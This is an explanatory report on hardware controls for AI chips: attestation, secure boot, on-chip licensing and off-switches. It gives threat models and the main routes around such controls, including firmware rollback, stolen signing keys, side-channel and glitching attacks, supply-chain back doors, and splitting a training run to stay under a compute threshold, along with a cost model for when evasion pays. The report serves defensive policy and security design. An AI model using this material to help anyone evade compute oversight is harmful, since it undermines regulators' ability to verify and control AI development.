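# Hardware-embedded AI safety controls and the ways around them

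## What a hardware safety control is

A hardware safety control for AI is a feature of a computer chip that lets someone other than the chip's user check or limit what the chip does. Most of the literature calls it a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. These controls are for AI chips, also known as accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI. The main examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres that companies use to train and run large AI models. A chip with such a control might send a regulator signed proof of the software it has loaded, or stop working when its permission to run expires.

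*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the category broadly. The control may be in a network card or a switch as well as in the AI chip, and it may need no new circuits, only a software update that uses security features already on the chip. In this report, the operator is the party that runs the chip and controls the software on it, and the verifier is the party that relies on the control's evidence. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty partner, the chipmaker or a user of the AI system.

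### One job and its four layers

Suppose a company trains a language model on servers that contain the Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022 that much of this literature uses as its example. An engineer writes a program whose work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The program runs on the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, and calls the driver for each multiplication. The driver is the software on the host computer through which programs use the AI chip. It translates the request into commands, reserves memory on the chip and sends the commands across. On the chip, firmware handles start-up, power and memory. Firmware is low-level software that runs on small processors inside the GPU, where the engineer doesn't see it. The circuits that do the multiplying are below the firmware. The result goes back to the program, which uses it to adjust the model and then requests the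 next multiplication.

The operator has less control over the lower layers involved in running a job. It can rewrite the program at will. The chipmaker usually writes the driver, but the driver runs on the operator's computer, where an administrator can alter or replace it. The chipmaker also writes the firmware and, on recent data-centre chips, signs it, so the operator can install an approved version but, if the checks hold, cannot install its own. Nvidia designs the circuits and a factory makes them. Software cannot change them afterwards, though someone with physical access to the chip can still attack it with laboratory tools. When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the two share the operator's role. The customer writes the program and often installs the driver, while the provider keeps the machine.

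A check placed in the program or the driver is therefore about as trustworthy as the operator. AI chips already count their own arithmetic operations, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that these counters exist for debugging and the user can reset them. A regulator who receives a total from such a counter is still relying on the operator's word. Current regulation depends on figures of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit used to count AI computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the Act with a US executive order, since revoked, and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

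### The security terms, starting from a phone

An iPhone shows how a chip can enforce a rule on its owner. When the phone is switched on, its processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which was written at the factory and can't be changed. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, this program contains one of the company's public keys. Anyone can use a public key to check a digital signature, but only Apple has the private key needed to make one. The program loads the next piece of software, the bootloader, only if it has a valid Apple signature. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If either check fails, normal start-up stops and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it.

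The unchangeable program and its key form the phone's root of trust, the small part of a chip that every other check assumes is correct. On an AI chip, the root of trust also holds secret keys. Secure boot is the start-up process in which each piece of software runs only if an approved party has signed it. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) explain that the root belongs in hardware because an attacker who can overwrite firmware can also overwrite a root of trust made of firmware. Nobody can patch a mistake in an unchangeable root, so they advise keeping it as small as possible.

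Secure boot protects the device, but outsiders need attestation to verify what software it loaded. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, which changes if the software changes at all, and signs the set of fingerprints with its own secret key. A remote verifier can then compare them with the fingerprints of approved versions. Nvidia describes attestation for its GPUs as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This doesn't show that the chip is being used safely, because genuine firmware will also run dangerous training jobs.

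The last term is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud providers sell it as confidential computing. For example, a hospital could process patient records on a rented server without the provider seeing them. Designers of safety controls want the same isolation to protect measurements. The operator should be unable to alter a measurement made inside a TEE, so the verifier can trust the result without seeing the operator's code or data.

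### Five things a control may try to do

The proposals differ in what they ask of the chip. A control may try to:

1. prove which software is loaded, with a signed statement that the verifier can compare with a list of approved versions;
2. report the chip's location, usually by timing its reply to a server at a known place, since no signal travels faster than light;
3. recognise the workload, for instance by telling a large training run from a climate simulation through power draw, memory traffic and counts of operations;
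4. show that a guardrail ran, a guardrail being a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a rule;
5. stop an unlicensed chip, which slows down or shuts off unless its operator keeps renewing a permission.

Only the licence stops anything by itself. Proof of software, location, workload or guardrail is evidence that a person or an institution must then act on. The other items on the list also depend on the first. If the operator has been able to replace a chip's firmware, a report of the chip's location or workload means little, and a licence check may never run.

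### Where the idea came from

The proposals grew out of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. When it tightened the rules a year later, it asked the public for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and suggested that it might exempt chips that used them.

Two reports followed in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers (2024), was published on 8 January by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware, and its operating licence where the rules required one, were valid and up to date. Ten days later the research organisation RAND published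 *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), whose subtitle names the export categories from which the government had offered exemptions. It examined offline licensing, under which a GPU falls back to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. It also examined a "Fixed Set" design that lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with approved partners, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one supercomputer. Parts of the idea are older. Ansari's survey attributes to Yonadav Shavit, in 2023, a scheme in which firmware would save snapshots of a model during training for inspectors to examine.

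CNAS's follow-up report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), describes a case of the problem supporters hoped to fix. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Once a chip had left the exporter, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held it. The department therefore had to apply its rules to whole countries and classes of chip, which also restricted honest buyers.

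O'Gara and colleagues argue for controlling chips because data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Very few companies can design or make the best chips. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other computing unaffected. The reason not to rely on software promises is that an operator can falsify a log file with a text editor. To falsify a statement signed inside a chip, the operator has to find a flaw in the chip's security or extract its key, which supporters of hardware controls want to make expensive.

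### What the chips already contain

Many of the parts needed for hardware safety controls already exist. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the H100 is a Hopper chip) have a dedicated security processor that starts from read-only memory and serves as the root of trust. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how this processor acts before any other firmware may run. The H100 also has secure boot, a TEE, and secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Nvidia offers these together as confidential computing. The GPU starts up under its security checks, opens a protected session with the driver inside a TEE on the CPU, and produces a signed report that the customer can examine before sending any data. Other industries use similar parts. CNAS mentions that Google checks remotely whether attackers have compromised chips in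 its data centres, and that makers of multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

None of this hardware was developed to police AI. The table lists each feature, its current purpose, and what would have to be added to use it as a safety control.

| On data-centre chips today | Present purpose | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and secure boot | Keeping altered firmware off the chip | A module that also blocks a chip without a current licence |
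| Attestation and TEE | Protecting a cloud customer's code and data | Evidence that holds up against the chip's own operator |
| Performance counters | Debugging and tuning programs | Meters that the operator cannot reset |
| High-speed links between chips | Training large models on many chips at once | Links that work only between approved chips |

Estimates differ on how soon the controls in the right-hand column could be ready. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a minimal design for offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which builds on an earlier firmware-only proposal, warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point may defeat such designs. It proposes spreading thousands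 of small security blocks across future chips, with each block checking separately for permission to run. This should be much harder to defeat, but it requires a new generation of hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari's survey adds another four years before enough of the world's chips would have it.

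Ansari's survey sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness. Almost all of those it rated as ready to deploy are outside the chip: cloud billing records, electricity metering, on-site inspection, and export rules. Location checks that use timed messages ranked next, as needing engineering but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant metering and built-in off-switches ranked lower, as technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

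### The person under check owns the machine

Secure boot on an iPhone mostly benefits the phone's owner, because it keeps out malicious software and makes a stolen phone less useful. Confidential computing in the cloud guards against the provider, which risks losing customers if it cheats. A safety control can't rely on either incentive. The operator it checks usually owns the chip, keeps it for years in a private building, controls its electricity and network connection, and may gain a great deal by defeating the control.

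Existing products do not meet that standard. O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical protection of today's TEEs does not address untrusted operators or chips that run without inspection. CNAS makes the same point about commercial security features in general when a well-resourced attacker has physical access to the hardware. If an operator copies a chip's private key, an ordinary computer can produce that chip's signed statements, and they will pass verification. Once export controls or treaties relied on components that now guard cloud customers' data, the incentive to copy keys would grow, and the components would attract far more capable attackers.

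Owners also have reasons to distrust hardware controls. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones with a built-in way for government agencies to listen in. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. CNAS contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects the user's data, to show that hardware controls need not be back doors. The comparison is a little generous, because the Secure Enclave serves the phone's owner, while a control on AI chips would at least sometimes act against the owner's wishes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the mechanism's design so that operators can see exactly what it discloses, but they concede that this could also help people get around it.

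How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it and whether inspectors can examine it. CNAS judged that if inspections are occasionally possible, it may be enough for the chip to be tamper-evident, meaning that physical interference leaves traces inspectors can find. Without inspections, the chip's defences have to hold for as long as the owner keeps it.

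## Deciding what the control must guarantee, and against whom

A control that holds when a chip's owner is a cloud company with a reputation to protect may be useless when the owner is a government that has decided to break a treaty. Security engineers deal with this by writing a threat model, which states what a system must guarantee and who might try to defeat it. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of AI compute, argues for doing the same with hardware controls and specifying the threat before choosing the mechanism.

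A designer who starts from a feature that chips already have, such as attestation, and looks for a rule it could enforce also inherits the threat model the feature was built for. The H100's security features, for example, were built to protect a cloud customer's data. That protection is not enough against an owner who has the chip in a private building, which the designer would have seen by defining the adversary first.

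### What goes into a threat model

A threat model for a hardware control specifies what claim the control must guarantee, who would want that claim to be false, what they can access, and whether they mind being caught.

The claim should specify how much cheating counts as failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A laboratory that unlocks five chips after a year's work has not defeated a control with that goal. If the control protects a secret, such as the weights of a company's model (the numbers produced by training), breaking one chip may be enough to defeat it. The proposal also has the easily forgotten goal of preventing anyone from using the security blocks to shut off legitimate users, copy their data or corrupt their computations.

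CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation. The operator is the obvious adversary, but a licence that can switch off chips also gives a rival state a reason to attack the system that issues licences.

These people have very different levels of access. A cloud customer can change the program and often the driver. An owner can also take the chip to a laboratory. A state that hosts a chip designer or a factory may be able to alter the chip before anyone buys it. The list of targets should also include parts of the control outside the chip, such as the private key that signs licences. A thief who copies that key can license every chip without access to any of them, so *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

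*BARE-AI* (2026) states precisely what its control guarantees and against whom. It proposes an on-chip monitor against bit-flip attacks, which corrupt an AI model by changing individual bits of its stored weights. The guarantee covers an adversary who knows the model completely and causes the flips through software or by disturbing the hardware. If the adversary compromises the trusted firmware, only the underlying platform's own protections remain. A hidden circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass the monitor, and the guarantee excludes invasive physical attacks. These exclusions are reasonable for a company that wants to keep its own model intact, but not for a control on that company, because an unwilling owner would start with the firmware and physical attacks in a laboratory.

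### Who the adversaries are

CNAS answers the question about being caught with three settings:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to stay hidden.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large resources and do not care who finds out.

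O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same scheme and add that anyone designing a control to monitor compliance has to treat the chip's own users as possible attackers.

Volkswagen, for example, cheated covertly by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The scheme worked for years, but it depended on nobody outside the company finding out. A government that has publicly renounced a treaty does not depend on secrecy, and neither does a smuggler's customer in a country that will not prosecute, as long as the chips keep running.

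Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by capability. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, mostly use logical attacks. They might modify firmware where secure boot is weak, restructure a workload so that a classifier mislabels it, or exploit a bug in the licence-checking code. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle prevent the firmware attacks, but they don't help against disguised workloads.

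Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions can also mount selective physical attacks. With commercially available tools, they can infer a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions (a side-channel attack) or disturb its voltage so that a security check goes wrong (glitching). Ansari doubts that the blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches*, at about 40,000 transistors each, have room for the usual defences against these attacks. This concern is stronger for glitching than for key theft, because the main block design only checks signatures with a public key and holds no secret to steal. Some of the alternative blocks in the same proposal do store secrets, so the concern applies fully to both attacks there.

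States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam, probe its wiring or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and sees supply-chain compromise as the more serious state threat, because a back door added at the design firm or factory reaches an entire production run.

A threat model needs separate scales for an adversary's ability and its fear of discovery, because the two vary independently. A state that wants to keep the benefits of a treaty it has signed is a highly capable, covert adversary. It may become openly adversarial on the day it withdraws, with the same chips still in its data centres.

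### Six routes around a control

Most attacks on a hardware control follow one of six routes. For each route, the table also shows whether success on one chip carries over to others and whether an inspector examining the chip would find physical traces.

| Route | What the adversary changes | Does it carry over to other chips? | Physical traces on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed workload or driver | The program, or the software on the host computer | Yes, at almost no cost | None |
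| Changed firmware | The low-level software on the chip | Yes, if the chips share the flaw | Usually none |
| Forged evidence | The signed statements or licences that the control relies on | With a stolen licence-signing key, yes; with one chip's key, only for that chip's identity | At most on the chip that gave up its key |
| Physical interference | The circuits, voltage or enclosure | No, the work starts again on each chip | Often |
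| Supply-chain compromise | The design or the manufacturing | Yes, to the whole production run | Hard to find even in a laboratory |
| Moving to other chips | Nothing on the controlled chip | As far as the supply of unmonitored chips allows | None |

A developer may be able to evade a control by changing the workload, without breaking anything. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers could in theory have presented the training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each. A rule that applied only to single runs above, say, 10^23 FLOP would not have covered any of them, even if every run had been measured correctly.

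Whether an adversary can forge evidence depends on how the chip identifies itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary. It suggests using a private key or a physical unclonable function, which derives an identity from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. It rates such identification as highly feasible within one to three years.

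Supply-chain compromise is the hardest route to rule out. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, gives reasons to doubt that such checks are enough. It mentions a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious change in the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout, so that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to find it. It also notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

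An adversary can also combine routes. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, expects that a state would extract a control's firmware, reverse-engineer it to look for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Slow, expensive work on one chip can therefore lead to a firmware attack that works on every chip that runs the same firmware. A designer may wrongly assume that the whole attack needs a laboratory because the first step does.

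### When circumvention pays

Suppose an operator spends F once to find a way around a control, then c on each chip to apply it, and gains v from each chip it frees. With n chips, circumvention pays when

F + n·c < n·v

If v > c, circumvention pays only when n > F / (v − c). If c ≥ v, it never pays, however many chips the operator has.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $5 million and v is $20,000. For scale, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. If c is $2,000, each chip brings in $18,000 after its own costs, and the operator breaks even at about 278 chips. At that c, the Malaysian smuggler who bought 2,400 chips would have made about $38 million. If c is $30,000, the operator loses $10,000 on every chip in addition to the $5 million.

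Now suppose the workaround is software that costs $100 million to develop and nothing to copy. It pays for anyone with more than 5,000 chips, even though the one-time cost is twenty times higher. At 100,000 chips, the development cost is $1,000 per chip. Raising F keeps out small operators, while raising c above v keeps out everyone who values a chip at v. Rohlf reaches a similar standard, that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A control fails that standard if every chip shares one exploitable memory error, but comes much closer if the attacker has to extract a different key from each chip with custom equipment.

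The formula leaves out another advantage that software breaks give the attacker. Whoever finds one can sell or publish it, which brings F close to zero for the next operator. The method for a laboratory attack can also spread, but each buyer still has to do the laboratory work. A break that operators can copy in software therefore deserves more attention than one that needs skilled work on each chip, even if the laboratory attack looks more impressive in a demonstration.

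The verifier's cost of fixing a flaw also depends on where the flaw is. A firmware flaw can be patched cheaply if the operator can be made to install the patch, though Rohlf points out that patching is harder when the device is in an adversary's hands. If the flaw is in the circuits, the only complete remedy may be new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

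Failed attempts make an attack less profitable, especially if they destroy the chip. Suppose the attack costing $2,000 per chip works only half the time and ruins the chip when it fails. Each success then takes, on average, two attempts and one replacement chip, for a total of $34,000, well above the $20,000 gain. At these prices, the attack has to succeed almost two-thirds of the time to break even. *Embedded Off-Switches* uses this effect by placing the security circuits right next to circuits that the chip needs for ordinary work, so that an attempt to edit one risks damaging the other.

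The value of v depends on the adversary, so a value of c that deters a company may not deter a state. For a company avoiding a reporting rule, v is the cost of compliance. For a government that cannot buy advanced chips legally, v may be several times the chip's price. Ansari's view that editing thousands of chips is economically implausible looks less secure against a well-funded adversary. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches* is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost it $300 million, leaving $700 million to disable their controls. The project could therefore afford to do this for all 10,000 chips unless c exceeded $70,000 per chip. Shortages of specialised equipment and staff, and the number of chips ruined in the process, are probably better reasons to expect such attacks to stay small.

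A high c also has limited value, because an operator who can get an equivalent unmonitored chip for $40,000 will not spend $60,000 on freeing a controlled one. Rohlf argues that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the control, adversaries will take the shortest path to the computing power they need.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth having. A threat model written when only states could profit from a capability may therefore leave out companies or criminal groups that can profit from it a few years later. Chips stay in use for years, so the designer has to consider the adversaries a chip will face throughout that time.

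### Evidence of tampering as a standard

Ansari argues that a control does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as circumvention costs commercial and non-state actors more than compliance and a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence that someone can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but cannot physically stop them.

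*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a chip tamper-proof if breaking into it destroys its capabilities, for instance through a tamper-responsive enclosure. The paper rates this as moderately feasible, within one to five years. Choosing between tamper-proof and tamper-evident chips is partly a matter of deciding whether the response to tampering is built into the chip or left to a person who inspects it afterwards.

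Leaving the response to people works well against an adversary who fears discovery. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes its condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The defender can rely on random checks against a covert attacker, who loses everything the first time an attempt is discovered, whereas an open attacker can try again after every failure.

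The earlier example shows that deterring tampering may take few checks. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and physically alters 1,000 of them, for a profit of $13 million. Inspectors take apart 50 chips chosen at random and always recognise tampering. They have an over 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip, so a penalty only slightly above $13 million would remove the incentive. If they inspect five chips, the chance falls to 41% and the penalty has to exceed about $32 million. Altering fewer chips lowers the operator's risk of being caught but also the profit. At 278 altered chips the profit is almost nothing, and an inspection of 50 would still detect tampering about three times in four.

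The calculation assumes that tampering leaves traces on every chip the operator frees, but copied software leaves none. If the operator steals one chip's key in a laboratory, only that chip carries traces, and the operator can report it as broken and scrap it. A tamper-evident package therefore deals with physical interference but leaves most other routes open. Some of those need different evidence, such as firmware attestation.

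CNAS says that on-chip controls would also need a way to track who owns each chip, and inspections where the setting requires them. Inspectors must then decide what a failed check means, because it may come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a software error. Deterrence weakens if an operator can plausibly blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but false alarms may destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing for common false alarms in advance and agreeing on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

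A skilled adversary may leave no trace. The same draft points out that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the methods that have proved reliable. Seals, cameras and unclonable identities are unlikely to give full assurance against a highly capable state soon, if ever, according to the draft, so it assumes continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even guards. This is a heavier burden than the occasional inspection that makes tamper-evidence attractive.

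The standard fails against an openly adversarial owner. If the owner does not care about being caught, the penalty for being caught is zero in the formula, and even certain detection does not deter them. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors, and less than four years later it tested a nuclear weapon. The seals provided evidence and other governments had some warning, but nothing at the site could stop the work. With AI chips the warning might be shorter, because the forbidden activity could begin as soon as the owner had defeated the control.

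Tamper-evidence is therefore a sensible standard for a domestic regulator who can enter the data centre, or for a treaty whose members want to remain in it. CNAS treats it as an intermediate stage, and proposes hardening later generations of chips until inspections are less necessary and licensing exports to different regions according to the device's security features. It also recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips, which would help replace guesses about F and c with evidence.

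It is uncertain whether hardening can secure a control against an openly hostile owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that without a major effort, on-chip controls will probably have unfixable flaws that allow circumvention, especially if the controls are complex. It suggests separate verification hardware as an alternative, because designers can make it more secure without redesigning the AI chip. But separate devices still need protection from the owner of the building. Until a control has withstood serious attempts to break it by people with physical access to the chip, an exporter who ships to an openly hostile owner should plan as if the chip had no control.

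## Proving which firmware and software a chip is running

Suppose a regulator approves one version of a GPU's firmware because it meters large training runs, and a company reports that all its chips run that version. The regulator can check this remotely through attestation, in which each chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. Attestation depends on seven steps, starting in the factory, and a company that wants to run different firmware needs to defeat only one of them.

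### The chain from the factory to the verifier

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses in each GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the key as unique, permanent and readable by only one of the chip's security processors. According to Nvidia's blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes its signing key to software, firmware or the host computer. Without such a secret, the regulator could not tell a GPU from an ordinary computer imitating one. If every chip had the same key, a thief who extracted it from one chip could imitate all of them.

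When the GPU starts, secure boot lets it run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. On Hopper chips, the driver on the host computer sends the main firmware to the GPU, where a security processor checks the signatures before starting it. The operator can therefore send altered firmware, but the GPU should refuse it. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then keeps the loaded firmware from changing until the next reset. Without these protections, the operator could replace the firmware that takes part in attestation and have it report whichever version the regulator had approved.

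A valid signature proves to the regulator that the firmware came from Nvidia, but not that it is the version with the meter, because Nvidia has signed many versions. The chip therefore computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each component as it loads. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A verifier also has to know which mode the chip is in, because Nvidia's GPUs have a development mode that keeps encryption on but gives programmers access to the performance counters.

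The regulator sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and the chip must include this number in its reply. Otherwise the company could save a valid report on Monday, install other firmware on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. If the company could predict the number, it could collect the chip's replies before changing the firmware.

The chip puts the hashes, its settings and the random number into a report and signs it with an attestation key derived from its permanent identity. The report then leaves through the driver and the network, both of which the company controls, so the company could edit the report if it weren't signed.

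A signature shows that the signer holds a certain key, but anyone can create a key on a laptop. The regulator therefore checks the chip's certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of signatures, usually running through other certificates, links this certificate to an Nvidia root key that the regulator already knows. Without this check, the regulator could accept a validly signed report from a chip that does not exist. The regulator also has to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, meaning declared them invalid before they expire.

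At this point the regulator has trustworthy hashes but doesn't know which firmware and software versions they represent. To identify them, it needs a list of hashes for approved versions, which Nvidia calls a reference integrity manifest. Nvidia runs a remote service that checks the GPU's report, together with a report from the server's CPU, against known-good values. A cloud customer releases secrets to the server, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after the check succeeds. A regulator could require the same check before, for example, renewing a licence.

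Nvidia writes the firmware, signs it, certifies the chips and publishes the list. This matters little to a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, but a government that suspects a back door has no independent party to ask. It can study Nvidia's open-source verification tools, but the firmware behind the hashes is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer what the H100's security processors do by intercepting messages between them and the driver. Nvidia assigned attestation to one processor in a company talk and to another in its patents. The researchers consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect auditors to find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than to check a dedicated processor,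 and they propose an open-source design for the latter.

A regulator also needs attestation more often than a cloud customer does. According to Nvidia, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits a customer who wants to know whether it is safe to send data. A regulator who cares about the next six months has to repeat the challenge at times the company cannot predict. Even a fresh report describes the software as it was when the chip loaded it, so if the company exploits a flaw in the running firmware, the hashes stay the same and the report still passes.

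### Old versions, stolen keys and slow revocation

Suppose version 5 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an operator turn off the meter, and version 6 fixes the flaw. Nvidia's signature on version 5 is still valid, so secure boot alone would let the operator reinstall it. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher one. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's confidential computing should withstand. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a list of supported firmware and driver versions, rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier for users who run its security modes on Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later.

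Rollback protection does not help if a chip never receives version 6. The regulator also has to remove version 5 from its approved list, so that chips still running it fail the next check. The list would not be enough by itself, because an operator could load version 6 for the check and return to version 5 afterwards. The drawback of combining the two is that honest operators cannot return to an earlier version after a bad update. For example, Nvidia warns in its matrix that Hopper firmware 1.6.0 could make a GPU in an eight-GPU security mode lose its connection to the host during start-up.

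Genuine software from the chipmaker may also fail to enforce the rule. In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop anyone from removing the limiter. In March Nvidia itself published a developer test driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. A spokesperson told The Verge that the driver had accidentally included code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies.

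A genuine Nvidia driver defeated the limiter, so nobody had to steal a key or forge a signature. Attestation would have identified the driver correctly, but a verifier that accepted every genuine Nvidia driver would have approved it. A safety control's list of approved versions should therefore include only those that someone has tested against the rule it enforces, and whoever maintains the list must be able to remove a version quickly. Withdrawing the download instead would not affect the copies people already have.

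Someone who steals a company's signing key can make altered firmware that chips accept as genuine. The hashes would still reveal the alteration, unless the thief could also replace the component that computes them. In 2023 a ransomware group leaked keys it had taken from the computer maker MSI. According to the security firm Binarly, they included keys for the start-up checks of more than a hundred MSI products. The hardware of those machines was permanently set to trust the leaked keys, so a software update could not fix the problem. Similarly, Ansari reports that if experts stop trusting a cryptographic method built into hardware, owners have to replace the chips that use it.

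The disruption from revoking a key depends on how many chips rely on it. If an attacker extracts the key of a single GPU, Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate, and the owner loses the use of one chip. Detecting the theft is harder, because the attacker has no reason to disclose it. If a whole production run relies on the same key, revoking it also locks out every honest owner, so the company will be tempted to wait.

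Revocation also fails if the software that checks signatures ignores it. In 2022, hackers who had broken into Nvidia published two certificates that the company had used to sign Windows drivers, along with their keys. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and malware with Nvidia signatures was circulating within days.

A flaw in the signature check can do as much damage as a stolen key. In February 2025, Google's security team disclosed that several generations of AMD processors would accept microcode that AMD had not signed. Microcode is the lowest layer of a CPU's instructions that its maker can update. The attacker needed administrator control of the server, which its operator has by definition. As a harmless demonstration, the team released an update that made the random-number instruction always return 4. The flaw also threatened AMD's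 TEE, one of the two that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on.

Google had reported the flaw to AMD in late September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in mid-December, almost 12 weeks later. Data centres then had to install it. Google advised users of AMD's TEE to check their attestation reports for the new version numbers. Verifiers could therefore use attestation to find machines without the fix, but before AMD released it, even a careful verifier had no fixed version to require.

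A verifier has to decide how long to accept a version with a known flaw. If it rejects the old version immediately, honest operators who have not yet tested the update lose the use of their machines. A grace period gives dishonest operators the same time to exploit the flaw. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would complete about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 30 days. A one-month grace period can therefore be long enough to complete a training run that the regulator wanted to know about.

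Nvidia's matrix shows one possible compromise. It records a status for each version's manifest, and one status is a certificate hold, which under the general standard for certificates is a suspension that the issuer can later lift. A regulator could accept versions on hold for small jobs but not for large ones. It would then need another way to know the size of the job.

### Nvidia's confidential computing, from one chip to a rack

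The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with confidential computing, but it needs a server CPU with a trusted execution environment, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These create a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several can share one physical server. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's administrator does not have.

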